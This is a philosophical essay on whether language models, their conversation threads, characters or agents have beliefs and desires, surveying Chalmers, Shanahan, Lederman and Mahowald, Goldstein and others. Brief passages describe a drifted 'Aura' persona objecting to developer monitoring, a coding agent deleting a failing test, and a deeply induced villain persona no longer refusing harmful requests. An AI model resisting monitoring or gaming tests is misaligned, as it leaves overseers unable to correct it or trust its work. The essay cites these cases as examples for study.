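In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers asks what a user is talking to. He ascribes to it only quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them. According to Beckmann and Butlin in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), he wants the answer to meet five conditions. The subject should process the user's words and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and have coherent apparent beliefs and desires. The beliefs and desires that theorists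 ascribe to it should be those it appears to have. It should also be a single, unified system.

One candidate is the model, the mathematical function that the architecture and weights define. Chalmers rejects it because a function is an abstract object, which need not exist as a running system. The function also stays the same throughout a conversation, while the thing a user talks to seems to change as it learns about her. And the function produces such different behaviour in different contexts that no single character fits it. Beckmann and Butlin report that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also reject the model, because beliefs and desires do not predict its behaviour well.

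The thing interpreted could be a piece of hardware running the model, which is at least concrete. But a company may process a user's first message in New York, her second in Texas and her third in California, so she would be talking to three subjects in turn. One processor also handles many conversations at once, so its outputs would mix the words of a doctor the model plays for one user with those of a villain it plays for another.

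Chalmers's third candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines it uses. An online essay, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, repeats his comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers in several places keep track of the cart's contents, but the cart is a real virtual object that a customer can use reliably. Chalmers objects to this candidate because a company can switch models during a conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons for longer. The virtual instance would end at the switch, although the user seems to go on talking to the same thing.

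Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, and Congdon (2025) quotes the definition in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. One instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversation history, including the latest message and reply, as its own context. A thread is a series of instances linked in this way, each counted only for the time it spends on that conversation. Chalmers likens the link to memory. He is sympathetic to psychological theories of personal identity, on which a person persists through connections such as memories and intentions, even without the same body.

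The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a transcript is too weak a link to give a user one lasting partner, and he calls the user's sense of having one the "persisting interlocutor illusion". *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* quotes his comparison with a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Each doctor passes a full transcript to the next, but this does not make them one person. The essay replies that two doctors differ in nearly everything except the notes they have read, whereas two runs of one model on the same text have the same weights and the same input. To make the cases parallel, we would have to give the second doctor the first one's brain and all of her past experience. This is a good reply, but it covers only conversations in which the model stays the same.

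The thread also faces a difficulty about dispositions. Write P(r | c) for the probability that a model gives reply r in context c. The model's dispositions are these probabilities for every possible context. If a thread has history h, its dispositions are

P(r | h followed by x)

for every message x that the user might send next. At the start of a conversation h is nearly empty, and x could be anything, including an instruction to play a villain. The new thread therefore has almost exactly the same dispositions as the model. If the variety of its behaviour prevents the model from having coherent beliefs, it ought to prevent the new thread from having them too.

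A defender of threads can answer that some messages change a subject, while others only bring out what it is already like. We do not decide what a woman believes today by asking what she would say after a year in a cult. The answer is reasonable, but it requires a rule for telling the two kinds of message apart. The definition of a thread does not contain one, because it mentions only that a history is passed on.

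### Switching models during a conversation

Suppose an assistant tells a user to fly to Canberra to see the national parliament, and the company then routes her next question to a different model. On Chalmers's definition, the thread continues because the new model receives the whole conversation. Congdon notes that GPT-5, a system OpenAI released in 2025, could send one message to a fast model and the next to a slower one. He misapplies the definition by counting these as two threads. They form one thread, and Chalmers introduced threads to get this result.

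Congdon describes a more difficult case in which two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, take turns writing one token at a time. He has not tried this but expects the text to be coherent. He concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the scale of single tokens. An interpretationist could conclude the opposite, because a single token is far too little behaviour to interpret. The two models together have the kind of pattern that interpretation requires if we can predict their combined text by ascribing beliefs to its author.

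Beckmann and Butlin argue from how the network works that switching models replaces one mind with another. As a model processes a conversation, it stores numbers for each token in a KV cache, which it can use when processing later tokens. A new model cannot use the old model's cache, because those numbers work only with the weights that produced them. It has to process the transcript from the beginning and build its own.

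In their example, Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers found that a pattern of activation for "rabbit" was present before Claude began the line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those two words without the plan for the rest, and might finish with "habit". When a conversation moves to another server running the same model, that server usually has to rebuild the cache too, but it gets nearly the same numbers, so the plan survives.

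This argument assumes that beliefs and intentions are particular states inside a system, as Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge. An interpretationist need not accept that, and one who also accepts claim C cannot use the argument, since it depends on what happens in the cache. On a purely behavioural view, whether there is a new subject depends on how differently the two models would continue from the same history. If the second model gives the same travel advice and defends it in the same way, there is no reason to count a new subject. If it insists that the parliament is in Sydney and denies ever having recommended Canberra, the thread as a whole is a poor candidate for a single believer.

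### Prompts that change the character

A prompt can disrupt a thread's coherence more than a change of model can. Congdon points out that if he tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once. He thinks something a single prompt can reverse is a prediction tied to its context, and that calling it a psychological state is unhelpful. Telling the model to act as a Python interpreter removes nearly everything that made it seem like a conversational partner, yet the thread continues.

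But an actor's beliefs do not reverse when she plays a villain. Berczi and Kim (2026), whose work Beckmann and Butlin cite, found that a helpful assistant playing the Harry Potter villain Voldemort still refused harmful requests. When they induced the character more deeply, the model no longer refused. The refusals suggest that in the shallower case an assistant was pretending. An observer can detect these refusals without examining the network's internals. The Python case may be similar. If the assistant can explain in plain English why it printed "Sydney", and still says that the capital is Canberra, the simplest interpretation is that it was following an instruction.

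Goldstein and Lederman's account of what models want fits these cases. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, each instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants whatever the prompt tells it to pursue. On this account, when a user asks for a villain, playing the villain is one more goal of a helpful assistant.

The account works less well when a character changes without anyone telling it to. Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new AI entity, which he calls Aura, emerged during their long conversations with a model. They often say that it has projects of its own, and many are convinced that it is conscious.

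Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a change of this kind in *The Assistant Axis*, which Beckmann and Butlin discuss. They had three openly available models play 275 roles, such as analyst, ghost and bohemian, and recorded the average activations for each role. They called the direction in which the roles differed most the assistant axis, with teachers and librarians at the assistant end and ghosts and demons at the other. They then gave one of the models, Qwen 3 32B, a conversation that gradually led it to focus on its own experience. As the conversation went on, the model's activations moved steadily away from the assistant end, and it began to say that it was conscious. When they kept the activations from falling below a certain point on the axis, the model stopped behaving like Aura.

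This experiment shows that an assistant's character can drift through conversation alone. It does not show how many turns an assistant normally keeps its character, because the conversation was designed to produce the drift and the models were much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. Beckmann and Butlin also report a finding by Ududec and colleagues (2026) that once a conversation had pushed a model into a malicious character, the model was difficult to steer back.

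Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment to find out what sustains a character. They gave Qwen 3 32B an Aura conversation and then, without changing the text, edited the KV cache by shifting the stored numbers for the model's earlier replies by about 15 percent along the assistant axis. They asked each version "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model". They also asked twelve other questions about topics such as experience and safety, and had a language model score the answers from 0 for a typical assistant to 9 for Aura. The edit lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.1. The transcript alone therefore does not fix the character. But in ordinary use the transcript and the weights together determine what is in the cache, so the result does not refute Chalmers's account of threads.

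Suppose that an assistant agrees early in a conversation that its developers should monitor it. Later the conversation turns it into a character called Aura, which objects to being monitored and says "I never agreed to that". Whether this is false depends on who is speaking. If the subject is the thread, the same subject did agree, so the statement is false. Beckmann and Butlin also consider a view on which each stretch of a conversation with a single character is a separate subject. On that view Aura never agreed to be monitored, so its statement is true.

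Each answer has a drawback. If the whole thread is one subject, that subject's values can change completely. Defenders of this view can cite Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. He is usually thought to have remained the same person, and the model, like Gage, keeps access to what happened before the change. Dividing the thread by character gives more coherent subjects, but Aura then starts out with another subject's memories.

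A third view that Beckmann and Butlin take seriously identifies a subject with the mechanisms in a model that produce a particular character, wherever that character appears. On this view, a user who lost her account and prompted the same model to become Aura again would be talking to the same subject as before. But if two users gave Aura conflicting news in separate conversations, one subject would believe both reports. Beckmann and Butlin find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. The view also requires characters to have fairly sharp boundaries, and so far the evidence for this is limited.

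An interpretationist can assign content to some sentences without first deciding whether the subject is the thread, the character or the mechanisms. When the ordinary assistant says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the claim is the same in each case, since the dispositions behind it recur in millions of conversations. The choice matters for memories, promises and the word "I". It also matters for contradictions, because two conflicting statements express inconsistent beliefs only if they come from one subject.

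### A predictor or an assistant

The villain and the assistant might both be parts played by something else. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds developed this idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), mainly for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. A base model continues text. If the text begins by describing a conversation with a knowledgeable assistant, the most likely continuation is something such an assistant would say, so the system plays the assistant. Shanahan and his co-authors call the network and its sampling procedure a simulator, and the characters it produces simulacra. On their view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals, though a character can appear to have them.

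Shanahan and colleagues apply the idea of role play to false answers. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022, and it names France, the 2018 winner, as the current champion. A person who said this would probably believe it. Shanahan and colleagues say the model is playing a knowledgeable person in 2018.

An interpretationist can go further than they do and credit the network itself with attitudes. On the predictor interpretation, the network wants to continue a text as its probable writer would, and its beliefs are about what writers say. On the assistant interpretation, it wants to help the user and tells her what it believes about the world. Suppose a user asks what will happen if she breaks a mirror, and the network replies that she will have glass to sweep up and that the seven years of bad luck are a superstition. Both interpretations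 fit the reply, but on the assistant interpretation the network believes that mirrors have no effect on luck, while on the predictor interpretation it believes that a helpful assistant would write this reply.

Further prompts could distinguish a predictor from a helpful assistant. The user might put the same question at the top of what looks like a page from an old book of omens and leave the rest blank. A predictor should fill in the seven years of bad luck. A helpful assistant might do so too, as a piece of writing, so the user should then ask whether it is true and mention that she is about to pay someone to lift the curse. An assistant should tell her not to pay, whereas a predictor might keep writing as the book's author.

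Or she might begin with a series of earlier replies, apparently from the assistant, that endorse superstitions about black cats and ladders, and then ask sincerely about the mirror. A system that continues the pattern will warn her about bad luck, while one that says what it believes will answer correctly and take back the earlier replies. Base models are good at continuing patterns, so the predictor interpretation should fit them better than it fits a post-trained assistant.

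These tests can count against the predictor interpretation only if its supporters say in advance what the predictor believes about writers. Otherwise they can explain any reply, including a correction of the earlier answers, by saying that the system expected an assistant to give it. But to predict the correction, an observer must first work out what an assistant would believe and want. Adding a predictor that expects the assistant to say this does not improve the prediction.

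*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* uses a similar comparison for the game with Callum and Roberta, where crediting the players with minds makes it unnecessary to credit their characters with minds. With a chatbot, we may need to credit the character with a mind but not the player behind it. This changes if we want to predict what the same network will do with half a novel or a shopping list, where there is no assistant. So which interpretation is simpler depends on how much of the network's behaviour it has to cover, and we still have to choose between interpreting the thread and interpreting the model.

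Shanahan's later writing is more favourable to talk of belief. He still sees a reason for caution with a simple chatbot, because it cannot check whether a pot is full of water. But in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he holds that less caution is needed as systems gain abilities such as taking in images. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory could narrow the gap between playing a role and really having desires. An assistant with a camera could look at the mirror before it answered. Its answer about the glass would then depend on the mirror as well as on what people have written about mirrors, which counts against an interpretation that gives it beliefs only about writers.

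### The game of twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues also proposed a test of whether a model has settled on something before it says so. A user asks the model to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess the object by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the model says its object is not alive, is made of metal, fits in a hand and belongs in a kitchen. The user gives up, and the model says it was thinking of a spoon. The user then has it generate that reply again, and this time it says a corkscrew, which also fits all the earlier answers.

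Shanahan and colleagues observed that a model will sometimes do this, which could not happen if it had chosen an object at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the test into a web game for students, in which the same series of questions and answers can lead to different objects. It compares the game with one the physicist John Archibald Wheeler described, in which the object emerges from the questions instead of being chosen beforehand.

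The test is powerful because it repeats a situation exactly. We cannot return a human player to the moment before she spoke, but both runs of the model are identical until the random draw. If the runs name different objects, nothing in the network had fixed the object as a spoon, and the model's statement that it had been thinking of one was false. People can agree about this whether they think behaviour is evidence of belief or constitutes it.

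How unsettled the object was depends on how often each answer appears. A model that says "spoon" in 99 runs out of 100 has a strong leaning towards spoons, even if it never made a choice. The result also does not extend to everything a model says, since a user who regenerates an answer about the capital of Australia will get "Canberra" almost every time. An interpreter can therefore say that the model believes Canberra is the capital, and that it is committed to a metal kitchen object but not to a particular one. Similarly, a person can decide to buy fruit without deciding which fruit.

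Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could get round the problem by writing its object in a hidden note. Many current models can do this because they write out reasoning before they reply. If the model writes "spoon" in the note and the note stays in the context, regenerating the final answer should give "spoon" again. The note then settles what the model is thinking of. An interpreter who sees only the replies might be unable to tell this game from one without a note until she regenerates the answer.

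The authors say that the model keeps several possible characters open, just as it keeps several objects open, and narrows them down as the conversation proceeds. This fits a base model with a vague prompt. It fits a post-trained assistant less well, because training has made one character much more likely than the others before the user types anything. But the Aura conversations show that the model can depart even from this character.

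### Whether the subject is a fiction

One might avoid choosing a subject by denying that there is one. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) treats our dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. On this view, their outputs have no literal meaning, only meaning within a game that users play with them. Users can still learn from the game, which Mallory connects with how people gain knowledge from scientific instruments. Someone who reads "Canberra" on her screen may pretend that an assistant has told her the capital, but trust the answer because the system is reliable. Whether the thread or the character believes that Canberra is the capital is then a question about the game.

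Birch also compares chatbot companions with fictional characters such as Frodo Baggins. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* objects that a chatbot responds to what a user writes, whereas Frodo cannot respond to a reader. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* similarly contrasts chatbots with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway named Chuck befriends in *Cast Away*. We can predict what happens to the ball without attributing beliefs to it. But we have no practical way to predict a chatbot's replies from its circuits, and we can predict them fairly well by attributing beliefs and desires to its character. On Dennett's view of real patterns, this is enough for the character to have a mind.

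A fictionalist can accept that the predictions work. The philosopher Kendall Walton described a game in which children treat tree stumps as bears. In the game, a stump hidden in the bushes is a bear even if no child has noticed it. The children can discover bears and be wrong about how many there are, because the stumps are real. Similarly, a user can be wrong about what her assistant "believes", because what she imagines doesn't change how the network will reply.

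Goldstein draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In a comment on the online newsletter pauldfr, he writes that he and Lederman defend a version of "as if" mental states but hold that these really are mental states. They call their view objective interpretationism. Beckmann and Butlin report that the two ascribe beliefs and desires to individual instances and not to the model as a whole. On this view, the assistant in one conversation may believe that its user is a vegetarian and want to find her a restaurant in Canberra, while another assistant running on the same weights has no beliefs or desires about her.

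The fictionalist and Goldstein may agree about everything the two assistants would say or do, but they disagree about whether such predictable behaviour is enough for belief. To show that it is not, the fictionalist has to name something that people have and assistants lack, and the obvious candidate is an intention to communicate. But an interpretationist will say that an assistant has this intention, like a belief, if ascribing it makes the best sense of what the assistant does. The fictionalist therefore needs a separate argument that intentions require more, and the comparison with make-believe does not provide one.

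## The arguments that current models can be interpreted as believers

Someone who denies that assistants have beliefs and intentions still has to explain why the assistants' replies seem to mean something. One explanation is that the replies get their meaning from text that people wrote. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on knowledge without believing any of it. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view bibliotechnism, and they think it accounts for most of what models write. For example, a photocopied page refers to Shakespeare because the person who wrote the original did, even if the wind blew the original into the copier. Unlike a photocopier, a model also combines human words into new sentences, but it has learned from human text which combinations make sense.

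### New names for new things

Names that a model invents are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald had GPT-4 choose a real historical figure, make up a name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was executed when the Terror's leaders fell. "Marion Starlight" appears to refer to Robespierre. If nobody in the training text used the name for him, the model cannot have copied the name's reference from there.

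Lederman and Mahowald's other example is a picture that a model makes from keyboard characters. The model names parts of the picture and then uses the names to describe it. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so no one can have named them in earlier text. Lederman and Mahowald think this task is well within current models' abilities, because earlier studies found that models could draw pictures with code and change particular parts of them.

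Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some names that models invent refer to things.
2. These names do not get their reference from the training text or from the intentions of any person.
3. According to the standard theory of naming, a new name refers to something only if whoever introduced it intended it to.
4. So either models have intentions or the standard theory is wrong.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that invented names are some evidence that models have intentions, beliefs and desires.

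Lederman and Mahowald argue that no person's intentions explain why the names a model produces refer to things. The intentions of the human raters who help with post-training seem unnecessary, because models without this training also seem to write meaningfully, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that these models could name things too. The developers' intentions might give the names their reference, as the maker of a precise thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures that nobody has yet thought about. But if two teams built the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second team's model could produce names that refer.

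The user might also have intended the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining a program that sends a model random prompts and happens to send this one. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, even though no user intended anything. They find it more promising to appeal to readers, for instance by saying that a text means whatever would give its readers the most knowledge. But if a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before wet weather, a listener could learn from the croak that rain was coming, even though the frog would not have said so in English.

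These replies depend on judgements about imaginary cases, which someone who thinks of models as libraries can reject. For example, she can say that the name in the random-prompt case refers to nobody. Lederman and Mahowald express some sympathy for the view that most model text inherits its meaning but that invented names do not refer. Mallory would reject the first premise because he thinks a chatbot's words have meaning only within a game of make-believe.

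The Robespierre example also has a weakness that the picture example does not. With the picture, the model can pick out what it is naming by its place on the page. But much of the description of Robespierre also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day. Suppose the user asks who Marion Starlight is and generates the answer many times. If the model sometimes says Robespierre and sometimes Saint-Just, it had not settled on either, just as it had not settled on a spoon in the game of twenty questions. If it says Robespierre nearly every time, the case for interpreting it as having meant him is much stronger.

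How far the names should change someone's mind depends on what she thought before. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(names refer, if models have intentions) / P(names refer, if they do not)

Suppose someone puts the odds that models have intentions at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent, and thinks the names are twice as likely to refer if models have intentions. If she learns that the names do refer, her odds rise to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33 percent. A good theory of naming that did not require intentions would bring the probabilities that the names refer with and without intentions closer together, and most of the increase would disappear. Interpretationism mainly affects the starting odds. Someone who thinks that intentions require consciousness may start close to zero, while an interpretationist requires only suitable behaviour.

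Lederman and Mahowald wrote in a preprint that the names are evidence of attitudes for anyone with some confidence in interpretationism. In the published version, they conclude more carefully that the names are some evidence that models have attitudes "as these attitudes are understood by interpretationists".

They also give an argument that does not depend on names. For an interpretationist, a hypothesis explains behaviour well if it predicts accurately, covers many circumstances that we can specify in advance, and is easy to use. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use, but we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants this. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model replies that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Nobody could predict this reply by working through the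 weights, but it is easy to predict if we assume that the model believes what the user said and has general beliefs about professors.

This comparison leaves out a rival hypothesis that is just as easy to use, which is that the model lists whatever people usually write about professors of French history. To test between the two hypotheses, the user could add that Lu reads no French and works from translations, then ask how Lu should prepare a lecture on a French novel that came out last week. A model that goes by common associations will tell Lu to read the novel, while one that believes what the user told it should ask whether anyone has translated the book. Success on many questions of this kind would favour the hypothesis that the model has beliefs.

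### Whether models act

Interpretationists usually infer beliefs from actions, but a chatbot does little except write. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore examine whether models act in the way the theory requires. They describe a system's desires as the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs as whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together, so that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A system with beliefs and desires must therefore pursue the same end by different means as circumstances change. Goldstein and Levinstein find suggestive evidence that models do this, but they do not think it settles whether models have beliefs and desires.

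The objection that a model can only produce text does little to weaken these arguments. Some models already control robot arms, and one such system can find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up. We can also imagine a person who does everything by text and still has beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence from games is weaker. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to split some money, and if the responder rejects the split, neither gets anything. A 2024 study by Mei and colleagues found that the older of two ChatGPT models made more generous offers if it had already played the responder, while the newer one did not. The newer model asked for less as the responder after it had played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. But offers could also change simply because earlier text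 affects later text, and a change in the size of an offer is too little to show that a model has a plan.

Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and programming tools, provide better evidence. They divide a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try again when a test fails. Suppose a test fails because one file writes dates with the day first and another reads them with the month first. The agent finds the mismatch, changes one of the files and runs the test again. If the cause had been a missing file, the agent would have taken different steps to make the test pass. An interpreter who credits the agent with a goal and beliefs about the code can predict both responses.

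Goldstein and Levinstein list several features of current agents that complicate this interpretation. The agents get their goals from the user's instructions and usually start each session without memories of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that post-training produces only shallow tendencies, which depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Pretraining, post-training, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions all influence an agent, with no clear order of priority among them.

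An interpretationist should not care much where a goal came from. A builder who wants to finish a wall only because a client asked for it still wants to finish it. A belief that lasts only an afternoon can also explain what someone does that afternoon. Competing influences are a more serious difficulty. If an agent deletes a failing test when the user asks for "working code" but repairs the code when she asks for "code that works", neither the goal of satisfying her nor the goal of passing the tests explains both choices.

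Goldstein and Levinstein think instability of this kind may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One response they suggest is to treat each session as a separate agent, as Goldstein and Lederman do. Another is that a model always wants the same thing, such as to please the user, and sometimes says what it does not believe in order to get it. The second response can be tested. If a model wants to please, its answer to a question about taxes may change when the user reveals her politics, but should not change when she makes a spelling mistake.

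According to representationalism, a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right effects within the system. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is quite strong evidence that models represent the world, and expect further progress because researchers can inspect everything inside a network. Behavioural evidence about models is much more limited than the evidence we have about people. But even a representationalist needs to know whether these internal states guide what a model does from one prompt to the next. For an interpretationist, even a detailed internal representation of the world would not be enough for belief unless the model acted on it.

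### Agents with a written memory

In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some systems, which they call language agents, already have these dispositions to act. A language agent is a program that connects a language model to files that store its observations, goals and plans. Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 and placed in a simulated town called Smallville.

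An agent in Smallville records what it observes in English sentences. It uses a language model to pick out important and relevant memories and to draw general conclusions from them. It then writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident of the town, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions in its planning.

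*AI Wellbeing* argues that the agent's many conversations make sense if it wants to hold a party and believes that talking to the residents will help, and that little else connects the conversations. If interpretationism is true, this is enough for the agent to have beliefs and desires. The argument also works if beliefs are dispositions to behave and to reason, as some philosophers hold. But Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so on his view an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline case of a believer.

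The Smallville agent's memory helps an interpreter because it lets one goal shape the agent's actions over a long period. An assistant without a memory might suggest a guest list in one conversation and party games in another, but only the user would connect them. The Smallville agent finds out what its neighbours want and acts on it later. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally applies to situations where someone finds something out and then changes what she does and says. The party-planning agent comes closer to this than a chatbot that answers a single question.

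Memory also helps answer an objection based on Grace Helton's view that someone has a belief only if she is able to change it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights stay the same while people use it, which might suggest that it cannot change its beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that it can respond to evidence within a conversation. With a written memory, a correction can also last beyond the conversation. If a guest tells the party planner that she cannot come on Friday, the planner can still take this into account the next morning.

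*AI Wellbeing* treats the presence of a sentence in an agent's memory as the best candidate for a belief. An interpretationist should accept this only because of how the sentence affects the agent's behaviour. If a memory file said "You want to hold a party" and the agent never mentioned one to anybody, the sentence alone would not give it that desire. The argument is about the whole agent, including its files and the program that runs them, so it does not show that the language model inside it, or an ordinary chatbot built on the same model, has beliefs.

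### From an answer to a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, make a more ambitious argument about ordinary chatbots. They begin with what anyone can observe. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". If it attributes a book by Gareth Evans to John McDowell and you point this out, it acknowledges the mistake and corrects it. They then add a series of links between mental capacities:

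- If something reliably gives correct answers about a subject, it knows things about that subject.
- If it knows something, it also believes it.
- If it answers questions, it performs speech acts, and these are actions.
- If it acts, it has intentions, and these give it goals.

With some further links to understanding and reasoning, they conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans.

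Cappelen and Dever anticipate the objection that a model only predicts text. They reply that a hundred-dollar bill is only dyed cotton and linen, but it does not follow that it is worthless. They also argue that strange mistakes do not show that a model lacks a mind, since children make things up and adults remember events that never happened. These points weaken two common arguments against the view that models have beliefs, but they do not show that the argument for that view succeeds.

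The difficulty is that "answer" has more than one sense. The speaking clock, a telephone service, reliably gives callers the correct time. In an everyday sense it answers the question "What time is it?", but few people think it knows or believes anything, so Cappelen and Dever's links do not seem to hold for answering in this sense. They are more plausible if answering requires understanding the question and meaning what one says. But then someone who doubts that models have minds will also doubt that ChatGPT answers questions.

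Cappelen and Dever would say that we can see that ChatGPT understands. We know that a friend understands a question without examining her neurons or settling on a theory of mind, and they see no reason to treat models differently. ChatGPT does answer a wide range of questions, unlike the speaking clock, which would give the time even if the caller asked about Paris. But we also know that a friend is human, with an upbringing and a brain similar to ours. We can't assume these similarities with a model, so the same observation may be weaker evidence of understanding.

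The argument does not depend on interpretationism. Cappelen and Dever deliberately start from ordinary descriptions instead of a theory of mind, and they take no position on whether the links hold by the nature of belief and action. They need only the claim that we can reasonably infer one capacity from another. A representationalist could accept every step and add that each belief is an internal state. The argument could therefore be sound even if claim A is false, since it supports the conclusion that models have beliefs but does not explain what makes them beliefs. Cappelen and Dever also hold that their conclusions do not depend on how ChatGPT works inside, but leaving the weights out of an inference does not commit anyone to the view that the weights are irrelevant to content.

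*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a more cautious view. It treats our everyday habit of ascribing mental states to models as a reason to think they have them, though further evidence could overturn it. It applies this only to states such as knowledge, belief and desire, understood in a way that requires little of the system that has them, and it recommends more caution about consciousness. This view is easier to defend than the claim that ChatGPT is on a par with humans, because it allows that ChatGPT might turn out not to believe what it appears to.

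### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers uses quasi-beliefs to set the question of real belief aside. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, quotes his account of what it takes to be interpretable as believing that p. Roughly, the interpretation must make sense of what a system does and help to predict what else it will do in a wide range of cases. Chalmers keeps this condition from interpretivism but changes what follows from it:

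interpretivism: if S is interpretable as believing that p, S believes that p

quasi-interpretivism: if S is interpretable as believing that p, S quasi-believes that p

The second statement is true by definition, so an opponent cannot object that it leaves out consciousness or understanding. A researcher can use it to explain why an assistant recommends vegetarian restaurants, by saying that the assistant quasi-believes the user is a vegetarian, without first settling whether this is a real belief. An abstract for a talk Chalmers gave in May 2026 describes the systems we talk to as "at least quasi-agents", which leaves open whether they are more than that.

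Chalmers's definition of quasi-belief does not remove the problem of choosing between interpretations. Two interpretations fit the woman with the umbrella equally well. If being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having the quasi-belief, she has two contradictory quasi-beliefs about the chance of rain. If only the best interpretation counts, Chalmers needs a rule for choosing it, as any interpretationist does.

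Congdon thinks that we will eventually have to decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. For an interpretationist they are, because anything that meets Chalmers's condition is a belief. Everyone else needs a further argument, which the definition of quasi-belief cannot provide. The usefulness of quasi-beliefs in prediction does not show that claim A is true either, because a representationalist may find them equally useful for prediction, treating them as signs of what is going on inside the model.

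### Whether such beliefs are too cheap

If behaviour is enough for belief, many simple machines may have beliefs too. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that even a thermostat could have them, such as the belief that the room is too cold. Chalmers accepts that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and that a robot vacuum cleaner has them. Congdon adds that ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned people's statements back into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon feels that modern models differ in kind from ELIZA, but a term that applies to both does not explain how they differ.

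DeVita objects that interpretivism lets us ascribe mental states to machines that have nothing like them. We could say that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, or that a robot vacuum wants to clean the flat. These descriptions may predict what the machines do, but he thinks they misdescribe what happens inside. He also thinks that using words such as "believe" and "know" for models invites confusion, because they normally refer to states of living creatures with brains. He finds quasi-beliefs unhelpful too, because they give "hollow" explanations and may make us miss unusual states that models do have.

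An interpretationist will reject DeVita's account of what these words refer to. Lederman and Mahowald point out that people in the ancient world correctly ascribed beliefs to one another despite being wrong about how bodies work. DeVita's claim that the words can confuse people is more plausible. A user who hears that an assistant "knows" her medical history may assume that the assistant will remember it next month, as her doctor would.

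DeVita proposes describing models with "cognitive graphs". In a graph for a knowledge-like state, a query leads to the relevant parts of a store of information, and from there to an output. For a belief-like state he adds a number from 0 to 1 for how certain the system is, and for a desire-like state, a ranking of possible outputs relative to a goal. This avoids psychological words, but someone still has to decide which information a query is about and what the goal is. Suppose a user asks a travel assistant about "the capital" and gets a reply about Canberra. To draw the graph, we must already know whether her query was about Australia's capital or the money she needs to start a business, so the graph records an interpretation but doesn't show what makes it correct.

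Interpretationists can also answer the objection that their view counts too many things as believers. They can require that attributing beliefs to a system improve on other explanations of what it does. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is sufficient, from supplemented versions that add conditions. It reports that Dennett would exclude thermometers because beliefs must explain a system better than its physics or its design does. A thermostat fails this test because we can predict everything it does from the rule that it turns the heating on below a set temperature, and saying that it believes the room is cold doesn't change our predictions.

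Lederman and Mahowald exclude ELIZA in a similar way. Treating it as a table of stored responses is more accurate than treating it as having beliefs, and also predicts its mistakes. Someone who talked to it for an hour might still think it had beliefs, so under their test, people can be wrong about which systems have them. Congdon can also use the test to distinguish ELIZA from a modern model, since nobody has a description of the modern model's workings that is as easy to use.

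A robot vacuum that makes a map of the flat is a closer case. If someone moves the sofa, the vacuum may keep steering around the sofa's old position until it updates the map. We can predict this quickly by saying that the vacuum believes the sofa is still there, but an engineer who knows how the map works can predict it just as well without mentioning belief. On this test, ascribing beliefs helps little with the vacuum and far more with an assistant that can discuss the sofa, advise on where to put it and change its advice when the user measures the room. The difference is one of degree, and how easy the ascription is to use depends partly on who is making the prediction.

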